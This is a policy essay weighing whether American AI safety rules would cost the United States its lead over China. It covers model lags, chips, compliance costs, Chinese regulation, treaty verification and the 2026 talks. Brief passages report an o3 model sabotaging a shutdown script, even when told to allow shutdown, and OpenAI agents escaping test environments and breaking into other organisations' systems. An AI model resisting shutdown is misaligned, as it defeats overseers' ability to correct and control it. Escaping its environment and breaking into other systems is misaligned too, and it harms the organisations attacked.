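Irregular releases add more uncertainty, since a trailing model rarely performs exactly as well as an earlier frontier model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that an analyst can measure the trailing model's lag from the nearest frontier model above it, the nearest one below, or a smooth line through all the frontier models. On AISI's hacking tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scored between GPT-5, from August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, from that November (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). It was therefore five to eight months behind, depending on the method.

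If the leading models start improving faster, a follower's lag in months can also shrink while the gap in ability stays the same. On Epoch AI's index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, a rise of about 1.5 points a month. At that pace, the eight points between closed and open-weight models in 2026 would take more than five months to cover. Epoch AI puts the lag at four months, which suggests that the leading models are now improving faster. Small changes in the index don't mean much, since the margin of error can be wide. For Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, it covers 13 points, or about nine months of progress at the older pace.

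With those cautions, the gap seems to have narrowed until the summer of 2026 and widened afterwards. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, a record low, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a Chinese lag of up to nine months. In December the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked twelfth on Artificial Analysis's list.

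However, the same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version of the index, which Artificial Analysis revised in late October by adding software engineering, scientific research and more private tests. 祁 thinks the new tests exposed a weakness that the old ones had missed. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the new gap at 11 to 12 points instead of 18, and reported that on a separate index Kimi had reached the level of an American closed model within 93 days.

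Testers often treat "open-weight" as a stand-in for "Chinese", which complicates these comparisons. The strongest open-weight models in 2026 were Chinese, but Alibaba and others keep some of their best models closed. Unreleased models are a bigger problem. American companies use new systems internally before they sell them, and some never go on sale. Parrack (2026) notes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI cancelled a release in September 2026 over safety concerns. Public rankings leave out such models, so the real lead may be longer than the measured one. A law that delayed releases would also shrink the measured lead, even if Chinese models got no closer in ability.

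This evidence suggests that the best Chinese models were four to nine months behind the best American ones in 2026. That supports premise 2 of the disarmament argument, that the lead is small enough to lose.

### What chips contribute

The American advantage in computing power is much larger than the American lead in models. Parrack puts it at about nine to one. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years.

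The measured lead is shorter partly because no single American company owns all the American chips. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. If ten times the computing power gives a lead of 12 to 24 months, and each doubling adds the same amount of time, then 3.5 times gives a lead of about 6.5 to 13 months, which overlaps with what the testers found.

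CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* likewise argues that a country's total computing power matters less than how much of it one laboratory can concentrate. It judged that China had enough chips to match the leading American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 processors, and could possibly keep pace up to 300,000 or 500,000. It added that a single frontier model may need millions by 2030. China could therefore stay close for a while by pooling its chips, but this would get harder as training runs grow.

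Chips also determine how many experiments a laboratory can run and how many customers it can serve. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in a single year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, which did not happen on Epoch AI's index. The paper nevertheless argued that the US government should worry less about benchmarks than about keeping its advantage in chips. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expected this advantage to reinforce itself and the gap in models to widen.

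China cannot quickly make up the difference at home. Its chipmaker SMIC has lower yields and makes slower chips than Taiwan's TSMC. TSMC uses extreme-ultraviolet machines that only ASML of the Netherlands has managed to build. The AI Futures Project predicts in *Why America Wins* that catching up will take many years. Export controls keep those machines and the best American chips out of China, so the size of the lead depends partly on regulation.

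### Whether a lead lasts

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the word "race" is misleading because AI has no finish line, whereas the space race ended with the Moon landing. A country that builds a better military AI has an advantage only until its rival builds one too. It could make that advantage permanent only by using it to conquer the rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten the rival into submission. Arbel and Tokson think that politicians who have this in mind owe the public an open debate about it.

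They also argue that knowledge leaks, so a leader's progress helps its competitors. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. The company revealed little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, so competitors could invest in it with confidence. Four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1.

Distillation is a more direct way to learn from a competitor. A developer sends large numbers of questions to another company's model, collects the answers, and trains its own model on them. Anthropic counted more than 16 million such exchanges by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot in July 2026 of distilling an Anthropic model.

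Distillation may also explain why Chinese models do worse at some tasks than at others. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the best American models reached 28.5. In 41 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. The public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with hacking, so a developer who copies their answers would find fewer hacking answers to copy. If that is the reason, the American lead is larger in cyberattack, where it matters most for the military argument, than in general.

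Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and extreme-ultraviolet lithography, where success depends on factories, huge investments and skills that nobody can learn from a paper. This exception matters because the American lead in AI depends heavily on chips. Their argument is strong for algorithms and the behaviour of finished models, but much weaker for computing power.

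Leaks also reduce how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down. In *America First*, mtslive raises the possibility that slower American progress would also slow Chinese laboratories if they learn from American models. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They separate the capabilities China develops itself from those it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage.

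In a simple model, both countries normally progress at the same speed, a share d of Chinese progress depends on the American pace, and the United States slows to a fraction u of its normal speed. China then moves at (1 − d) + du times its normal speed and closes the gap by (1 − d)(1 − u) months every month. If the United States has an eight-month lead and slows to half speed, the lead lasts 16 months when d is zero and 32 months when d is one half. Nobody knows the real value of d, and it would probably fall as the gap closed and China had less left to copy.

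The best case for a lasting lead is self-improving AI, because extra chips would then provide extra researchers as well as extra experiments. Parrack estimates that a laboratory with 3.5 times the computing power of an equally capable rival could do research about 1.9 times as fast. Speed increases less than computing power because laboratories can't do all their research in parallel. If the speed advantage held for two years and nothing leaked, a Chinese laboratory that started level would end up more than eleven months behind.

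祁 suggests that self-improving AI may be why American models pulled ahead again in the second half of 2026. The timing fits, but Artificial Analysis changed its tests in the same months, and American companies tried to stop others from copying their models. If the crackdown on copying caused most of the widening, that supports Arbel and Tokson's view that Chinese laboratories had been learning a great deal from American ones.

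Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would make a lead permanent. They expect diminishing returns, with hardware, industrial capacity and electricity as the bottlenecks, and they expect competitors to catch up soon after their own systems start to improve themselves. But suppose self-improving AI makes research five times as fast, and the United States reaches this point six months before China. By the time Chinese research speeds up too, the United States is ahead by what would once have been 30 months of work, which China can now do in six. The lead lasts no longer than before, but it gives the United States a much larger advantage, which matters if a country could use those six months to disable its rival's defences.

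### What the rules cost

California's SB 53 puts its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must follow the safety frameworks they publish, and they have 15 days to report a critical incident. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. Neither law requires a company to get approval before training or releasing a model.

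Astral Codex Ten roughly estimates what such rules cost. The post puts the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, at $5 million and $15 million. It assumes that similar work would cost a large company $25 million, which is at most 0.1% of the cost of training a model like GPT-6, since that would be at least $25 billion. People at AI laboratories told the author that staff, complexity and delay would make the real figure about ten times higher, or 1% of training costs. Outside audits and checks on the location of chips might add another 1%.

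If ten times the computing power is worth 12 to 24 months, a 2% increase in costs sets a developer back by three to six days. A company that always trains with 2% less computing power stays a few days behind where it would have been, but doesn't fall further behind each year. The estimate rests on informal conversations, and its author favours safety rules, but even a 10% increase in costs would cause a delay of only 15 to 30 days.

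Rules can cost smaller businesses proportionally more. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that its proposed AI Act would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verification could add another €3,000 to €7,500. Together these costs equal 5% to 9% of the system's value. The estimate covered uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and it predates the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

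European regulation has also delayed products. Google opened its chatbot Bard to American users in March 2023 but did not launch it in the EU until July, after Ireland's data-protection regulator raised questions. Europeans waited almost four months, but Google could keep improving the model in the meantime.

Adam Thierer objects that developers have to comply with many state laws at once, and that small companies can least afford the lawyers. Astral Codex Ten considers a similar worry, that there might be ten rules and each might add 10% to the cost of training. Compounded, those increases would make training cost 2.6 times as much. At the same rate of converting cost into delay, a developer would lose five to ten months, which could be the whole American lead.

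So far, the laws don't add up in this way. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures states adopted in 2025, but many deal with matters such as deepfakes or the government's own use of AI and have little effect on training. New York also revised the RAISE Act to resemble SB 53, so developers can use much of the same paperwork for both.

Thierer's case is stronger when applied to rules for businesses that use AI. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as passed, required many institutions that use AI in important decisions to assess it every year for discrimination, notify the people affected and let them appeal. Astral Codex Ten argues that frontier safety rules cost almost nothing, but accepts that laws like Colorado's could discourage schools, hospitals and small firms from using AI at all. It also predicts that China will compete hardest in applying AI, for example in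 factories and drones. A state law could therefore help China more by slowing the adoption of AI than by regulating the laboratories.

A pause is different. The table below is based on the assumption that China keeps up its normal pace and that every delay holds up development as well as sales. The last row uses ten months, the Food and Drug Administration's target for a standard new-drug review, because Sacks warned against an "FDA for AI".

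| Measure | Time lost | What remains of a 4-month lead | What remains of an 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and testing that add 2% to training costs | 3 to 6 days | Almost all | Almost all |
| One law that adds 10% | 15 to 30 days | 3 to 3.5 months | 7 to 7.5 months |
| Ten laws that each add 10% | 5 to 10 months | None; 1 to 6 months behind | Between 3 months ahead and 2 behind |
| Six-month pause | 6 months | None; 2 months behind | 2 months |
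| Ten-month approval that also stops research | 10 months | None; 6 months behind | None; 2 months behind |

Premise 3 therefore holds for a long pause but not for reporting rules. Sacks's warning that "every month counts" is a fair objection to a licensing system that stops research while the agency decides, but a weak one to SB 53.

Parrack proposes capping the computing power that laboratories use for research while letting them go on selling AI. A laboratory with 3.5 times the computing power of an equally capable Chinese rival could match the rival's research speed with about 29% of its own computing power, and use the rest for safety, security and customers. The cap would work less well if China pooled its chips in one laboratory or if export controls failed, and Parrack considers both objections.

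### Whether safety rules help a country compete

Abiri goes further and argues that good regulation often speeds up innovation, because clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. The evidence for this is thin, and much of the research Abiri cites is about environmental regulation. In one of the papers, published in 1995, Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules can prompt innovations that more than cover the cost of compliance. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found in a 2017 review that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. Their review supports the view that regulation costs little, but not that it pays for itself.

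Abiri's car industry example has a similar weakness. Emissions standards helped Tesla because other carmakers had to buy credits from companies that sold clean cars. A duty to publish a safety framework creates no such market. Investors also don't seem to avoid lightly regulated countries. According to The Next Web, private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in the United States, which has no general federal AI law, compared with $12.4 billion in China. The Heritage Foundation's warning that a "safety" mindset could cost trillions of dollars is no better supported, since no country has yet tried strict frontier rules for long enough to measure the effect.

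Aviation is a better example of how trust can help an industry. For decades, other countries largely relied on American safety certification when they bought Boeing aircraft. After two crashes of the 737 MAX, China grounded the plane in March 2019, before the United States did, and American regulators kept it grounded for 20 months. Boeing lost billions of dollars, and foreign regulators began to check American decisions more closely. A serious AI accident could damage American exports in the same way. But buyers of AI also care about price and speed, and there is little evidence so far that they will pay more for a model because a government has tested it.

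Safety failures already slow AI companies down. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, after its agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. That is far longer than the few days' delay that reporting rules might cause. But a law would save that time only if it prevented such failures, and companies already have strong commercial reasons to prevent them.

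Safety rules could help the United States most by improving security. Chinese spies could quickly wipe out much of the American lead by stealing the weights of a frontier model, the files that contain what it has learned. Parrack argues that a slower pace would give laboratories time to protect themselves, and Astral Codex Ten notes that SB 53 makes large developers report how they secure unreleased models. But reporting alone won't stop a foreign intelligence service. A legal minimum standard of security would protect the lead better, though it would probably cost developers more than 1%.

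## Whether China would slow down too

Even a long pause would leave the American lead intact if China paused for as long. Premise 4 of the disarmament argument is that China wouldn't. Some people defend this premise by claiming, wrongly, that China hardly regulates AI. Others make the much more serious objection that the Chinese government would sign an agreement and then break it.

### What China regulates at home

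China had binding rules on algorithms before ChatGPT existed. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees the internet and much of its censorship.

| Rules | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Services that can sway public opinion register their algorithms with the CAC |
| "Deep synthesis" | January 2023 | Providers verify users' identities and label realistic synthetic media |
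| Generative AI (interim measures) | August 2023 | Providers answer for their models' output and use lawful training data; services that can sway public opinion also undergo a security assessment |
| Labelling | September 2025 | AI-generated content carries visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata |

In practice, a Chinese company needs the CAC's approval before it opens a chatbot to the public, whereas OpenAI needed nobody's permission to launch ChatGPT. Baidu unveiled its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August, when the CAC granted its first approvals. By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 generative AI services.

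China therefore already has something like the "FDA for AI" that David Sacks warned against. Its companies might have done better without the approvals, but they still stayed within months of the American frontier.

The assessment mostly covers content. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" and including discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and breaches of privacy. Providers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. Some of the permitted questions concern Chinese politics and history, so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss them at all. Under the standard, providers should also watch for AI that deceives people or copies itself, but there is no test for either.

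The interim measures also exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Under these measures, a laboratory can train a model of any size and use it to build the next one without asking the CAC. By contrast, California's SB 53 covers risks from models that developers use only internally but requires no approval before release.

Chinese officials discuss the risk of losing control of AI. Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable. In September 2025, a government-backed safety framework listed loss of control among the risks, but the framework is voluntary. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but not for 2025.

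Meanwhile the government is pushing AI into the whole economy. A 2017 plan set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and the "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Regulators also gave way to industry on the interim measures. The first draft would have required generated content to be true and accurate, while the final version calls for providers to take steps to improve accuracy.

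China regulates AI a good deal, and controls the release of chatbots more strictly than the United States does. But its rules restrict what the public sees and do little to slow development. They show that Beijing can make its companies wait and will do so to protect its political control, but they are weak evidence that it would do the same to prevent an accident.

### The case that China would cheat

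In a July 2026 paper published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank, Dodge and Hochberg base their case on China's record with trade agreements. They argue that China accepts the benefits of these agreements but uses state power to stop its partners from enforcing the obligations. In their account, Chinese companies gain access to markets where courts uphold treaties, while Beijing protects its own market.

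Because of that record, they expect an AI agreement to bind only the United States, where an employee could tell a reporter about a company's secret breach and a court could order the company to stop.

Dodge and Hochberg also think that a slowdown would help China as the trailing power. They think the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025, would serve China's interests in this way by delaying the United States and spreading American technology to China and its allies. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to attack about thirty organisations.

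Inspections would not solve the problem, they argue, because a government that discovers cheating still has to act on it. Other countries knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the political will to stop it. A country that obeys a treaty can also end up knowing less about the restricted technology than one that cheats and keeps learning about it. Even cooperation on safety can backfire. President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme shared nuclear technology for civilian use, and some of the materials and trained people ended up in weapons programmes.

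The point about political will is the hardest to answer. The historical evidence is less convincing because the examples of arms-control violations are German and Soviet, while the evidence about China comes from trade. Soviet behaviour was also more mixed than the paper suggests. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union let American inspectors in and destroyed more than 1,800 missiles, over twice as many as the United States did. Russia later broke that treaty, and the United States detected the violation.

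China's record outside trade is mixed too. In September 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through hacking. The agreement included no inspections. The intrusions seemed to fall for a while, but by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. In 1996 China signed the treaty banning nuclear tests. It has not ratified the treaty and has announced no test since, but the United States accuses it of conducting a small one in secret in 2020.

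The best example for the other side is CFC-11, a gas banned by international treaty because it damages the ozone layer. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions were rising again, and monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon dropped sharply. A limit on AI would be a much harder test, because the CFC-11 violators were factories rather than the state, and stopping them cost little. But these cases together suggest that Chinese compliance depends a lot on whether outsiders can measure it.

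### What inspectors could check

A government has less reason to cheat on a limit that also protects it. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a powerful model, the Communist Party would be among the first to suffer. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) described AI as a shared risk for the United States and China. Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite some evidence of this risk, from an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model was run 100 times with a script meant to shut it down. The model sabotaged the script in 79 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown.

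Even if AI endangers both countries, each government is tempted to keep going while the other slows down. The shared danger also gives China a reason to slow down only if Beijing believes in it, and China's targets for AI adoption make it hard to tell whether it does. An agreement would therefore need a way to verify that both sides were complying.

Dodge and Hochberg consider verification impossible, partly because one model has so many uses. That is a strong objection to a treaty on how countries use AI, but a weaker one to a limit on building frontier models, which takes a great deal of hardware. With cooling, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can spot a data center's buildings, substations and waste heat.

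However, they cannot see what the chips are computing, so researchers have proposed checks closer to the hardware:

- **Location.** A chip answers a coded message from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves nothing.
- **Training records.** Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later have to show a training history that matches the fingerprints, and inspectors could rerun parts of it.
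- **Monitoring devices and people.** Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent layers of verification in 2025, including security features inside chips, separate devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. They thought that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the tools.

A secret Chinese site with 10,000 H100s would need only about 14 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary data centre. At 40% of their top speed, the chips would perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in SB 53, would then take about 290 days, and one of 10²⁷ would take nearly eight years. Inspectors could therefore miss a modest project but would have a good chance of finding one that kept up with the frontier.

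This advantage fades as methods improve. If they cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, after two years the eight-year run would take less than eleven months. The parties to an agreement would have to keep lowering its limit or find smaller and smaller sites.

Some things are nearly impossible to check. Nobody can inspect an idea, and a spy can carry out a model's weights on a small device. Reinforcement learning, which developers increasingly use to improve their models, is also hard to detect, because much of the work consists of having a model produce answers and then scoring them, which looks a lot like serving customers.

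Inspectors would also start without knowing how many chips China has. Dodge and Hochberg point out that Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and that Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to such chips through cloud services. Chips that China makes itself would be even harder to count. A limit on the largest training runs looks checkable within some years if both governments admit inspectors and pay for the technology, but a general limit on AI progress does not.

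### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden. In 2026 the two countries took up the subject again in trade negotiations. On 21 September, two days before Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that their negotiators had discussed AI. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasted these talks with Trump's public rejection of guardrails.

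On 24 September, Trump said AI would be a big topic with Xi, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). He added that this was China's position too. Xi urged AI safeguards while at the White House the same day, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

The visit nevertheless produced an agreement that both governments put in writing. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), in The Korea Times, quoted those passages. China's state news agency reported the same two points in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Both the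 fact sheet and the agency's report said another exchange was scheduled to take place by November.

The White House reported that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", or SI, while Xinhua kept writing "artificial intelligence". SI is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so an SI dialogue is not specifically about superintelligence in the usual sense.

In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews noted in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) that this involved no commitment to slow AI development. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI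 Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific summit. Trump opposed global AI regulation there, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. But the two leaders agreed to set some guardrails for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

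China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but it does not mention guardrails. It does record an agreement on a plan for the general relationship, so the lack of one on AI is probably deliberate.

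The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the commitment. In one, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved, which would still allow a drone to select its own target in a smaller operation. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention such an agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

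| Date | Subject | Where it comes from | In writing from both sides as agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September | Dialogue on risks and benefits | White House fact sheet and Xinhua | Yes |
| 26 September | Channel for AI incidents | White House fact sheet and Xinhua | Yes |
| 10 November | Exchange of testing practices | Bessent's prepared speech | No |
| 19 November | AI under human control | Xinhua, as Xi's view | No |
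| 19 November | Guardrails for AI safety | Press report by BigGo Finance | No |
| 20 November | Humans in military decisions | Bessent's television interview | No |

The written results commit the two governments to talk and to warn each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs in September, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. A warning channel could also help build the habits and contacts a stricter agreement would need. But none of the items in the table would slow AI development, so we can't tell from the talks whether China would accept a slowdown. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

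### Why opponents call a mutual slowdown unilateral

Under a mutual slowdown, the United States would slow down only if China did too, so premise 4 is no longer an objection. An opponent would have to argue either that China would cheat without getting caught or that the deal would favour China even if both sides complied.

The second argument is right under some terms but not others. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead. If both countries halve their pace, China is still eight months of work behind, but that work takes it 16 months. If they instead agree on a ceiling at the level of the best American model, the United States stops at once, while China continues and catches up eight months later without breaking the agreement. A ceiling therefore helps the country that is behind, as Dodge and Hochberg fear.

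The United States and China would also disagree over how to limit computing power. The United States has about nine times as much as China, so it would want both countries to cut by the same percentage, which would preserve that ratio. China would want an equal cap on chips, which would erase it. China has good reason to reject a deal that keeps it in second place, and this may be a bigger obstacle to an agreement than inspections.

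The American lead makes cheating easier to manage. If both countries have agreed to halt and China runs a secret project at a quarter of its normal pace, the project would need 32 months to close an eight-month gap. Inspectors would have that long to find it. The margin would shrink quickly if Chinese spies stole an American model, or if the secret project produced AI that sped up the project's research.

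Opponents call even these proposals unilateral, partly because American limits might take effect first. The Sanders–Casar bill has an international clause, but its pause on advanced development would end once a new department had written safety rules, whether or not China had agreed to anything. Someone who expects the negotiations to fail will reasonably see that as the United States slowing down alone.

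The Trump administration has itself held back American models without asking China for anything in return. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter to treat its latest models as export-controlled, and the company withdrew them from public release, as Dodge and Hochberg recount. Hardly anyone would call this disarmament, though delaying a release is a much smaller step than halting development.

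Congress could answer the charge by writing the condition into the law, so that American limits would begin only after the president certified that China had accepted equivalent ones and that inspectors could check them. But a president who opposed a slowdown could prevent it by withholding certification.

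## How the argument became a party position

One of the early warnings about losing the AI race came from a Democrat who was arguing for regulation. In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said that the Chinese Communist Party "could leap ahead of us and set the rules of the game for AI", according to NTD's *Schumer Announces Framework for Regulating AI ‘Revolution’*. MeriTalk reported that he said in the same speech that a lack of adequate guardrails would stifle innovation or even halt it.

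Most politicians in both parties still accepted Schumer's premise about China in late 2026, but Republican leaders had changed the conclusion they drew from it.

### Common ground, 2023–24

In the autumn of 2023, Schumer held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and two Republicans, Todd Young of Indiana and Mike Rounds. The last, on 6 December, dealt with national security, and Schumer put competition with the Chinese government first on the agenda (*Senator Schumer Opening Remarks Ninth AI Insight Forum*, 2023).

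The four senators published a 31-page roadmap in May 2024 (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*, 2024). It left most of the rules to Senate committees. The senators backed at least $32 billion a year in government spending on AI outside defence, and Bloomberg's *Schumer’s AI Plan Urges Billions in Spending to Challenge China* (2024) presented this as a plan to stay ahead of China. Rounds defended the spending by saying China "now spends probably about 10 times more than we do", according to Lincoln Daily News' *US senators unveil AI policy roadmap, seek government funding boost*. He must have meant government spending, since private investment in AI was far higher in the United States than in China.

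Some Republicans were ready to go further than Schumer. In September 2023 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that an independent body license companies that build the most advanced models.

President Biden acted before Congress, issuing an executive order on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers report any training run above 10²⁶ operations and share their safety test results. The order, about 110 pages long, also covered civil rights, privacy, jobs and immigration. Republicans supported some parts far more than others. In an Ipsos poll that autumn, over 70% of people in each party supported safety standards and tests, but only 39% of Republicans wanted to admit more skilled immigrants, according to Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI-safety order* (2024).

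Trump promised at a rally late that year to cancel the order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans on his first day in office. The Republican Party (2024) put the repeal in its platform the following July, saying the order "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas". The platform's passage on AI is two sentences long and doesn't mention China, although the platform lists measures against Chinese trade elsewhere. Some critics of the order warned that it endangered American dominance over China, as the Washington Examiner reported that summer. But the party had committed to repeal on other grounds, mainly innovation and free speech.

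Adam Thierer blamed Biden for the split. In a statement that Defense One published, he said that the order "quickly politicized this issue" and derailed progress toward a bipartisan law. Frances Lee's *Beyond Ideology* (2009) offers some support for this view. Lee studied Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 and found that the parties divided more sharply over items on the president's agenda, even on subjects such as science and technology that have little to do with left and right. A president's success helps the president's party, so the other party has a reason to oppose the president's proposals regardless of their merits.

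"Derailed" seems too strong, though. Rounds and Young signed the Senate roadmap almost seven months after Biden's order. The fight that summer over SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI safety, didn't follow party lines either. Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill, Elon Musk supported it, and the state's Democratic governor vetoed it in September. Even Trump had told Fox Business in February 2024 that AI might be the most dangerous thing out there.

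### From repeal to "Winning the Race"

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Within a month the Labor Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had removed AI guidance from their websites, according to Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*.

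That same week investors noticed DeepSeek's R1 model, and on 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry. People making the China argument could now point to a Chinese product, which they had lacked when Republicans wrote their platform.

Vice President Vance presented the new policy at the Paris AI summit on 11 February, saying that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He described concern about safety as an obstacle to American leadership, which Schumer had treated as dependent on safety rules. China signed the summit's closing statement, but the United States and Britain declined to.

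In July the White House published its AI Action Plan under the title "Winning the Race". At the launch, Trump said that "America is the country that started the AI race" and promised that it would win, CIO Dive reported. The plan contained more than 90 policy actions. Some were in effect safety measures, including research on how models work internally and government testing of frontier models for national security risks. The administration had given up on binding rules for developers but kept much of the technical work that such rules would need.

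### Woke AI, censorship and Brussels

In 2025, few people had a firm opinion on how a government should test frontier models, but many already disliked censorship or European bureaucrats. Politicians could turn that dislike into opposition to AI safety rules by linking the subjects.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The institute had mostly worked on test methods and had no power to censor anyone.

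Trump signed three executive orders on the day of the Action Plan, according to *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), a client note by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Two of them promoted data centres and AI exports. The third, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", required agencies to buy only language models that met its standard of political neutrality. Companies that wanted federal customers had to meet that standard, so the order was itself a rule for AI developers.

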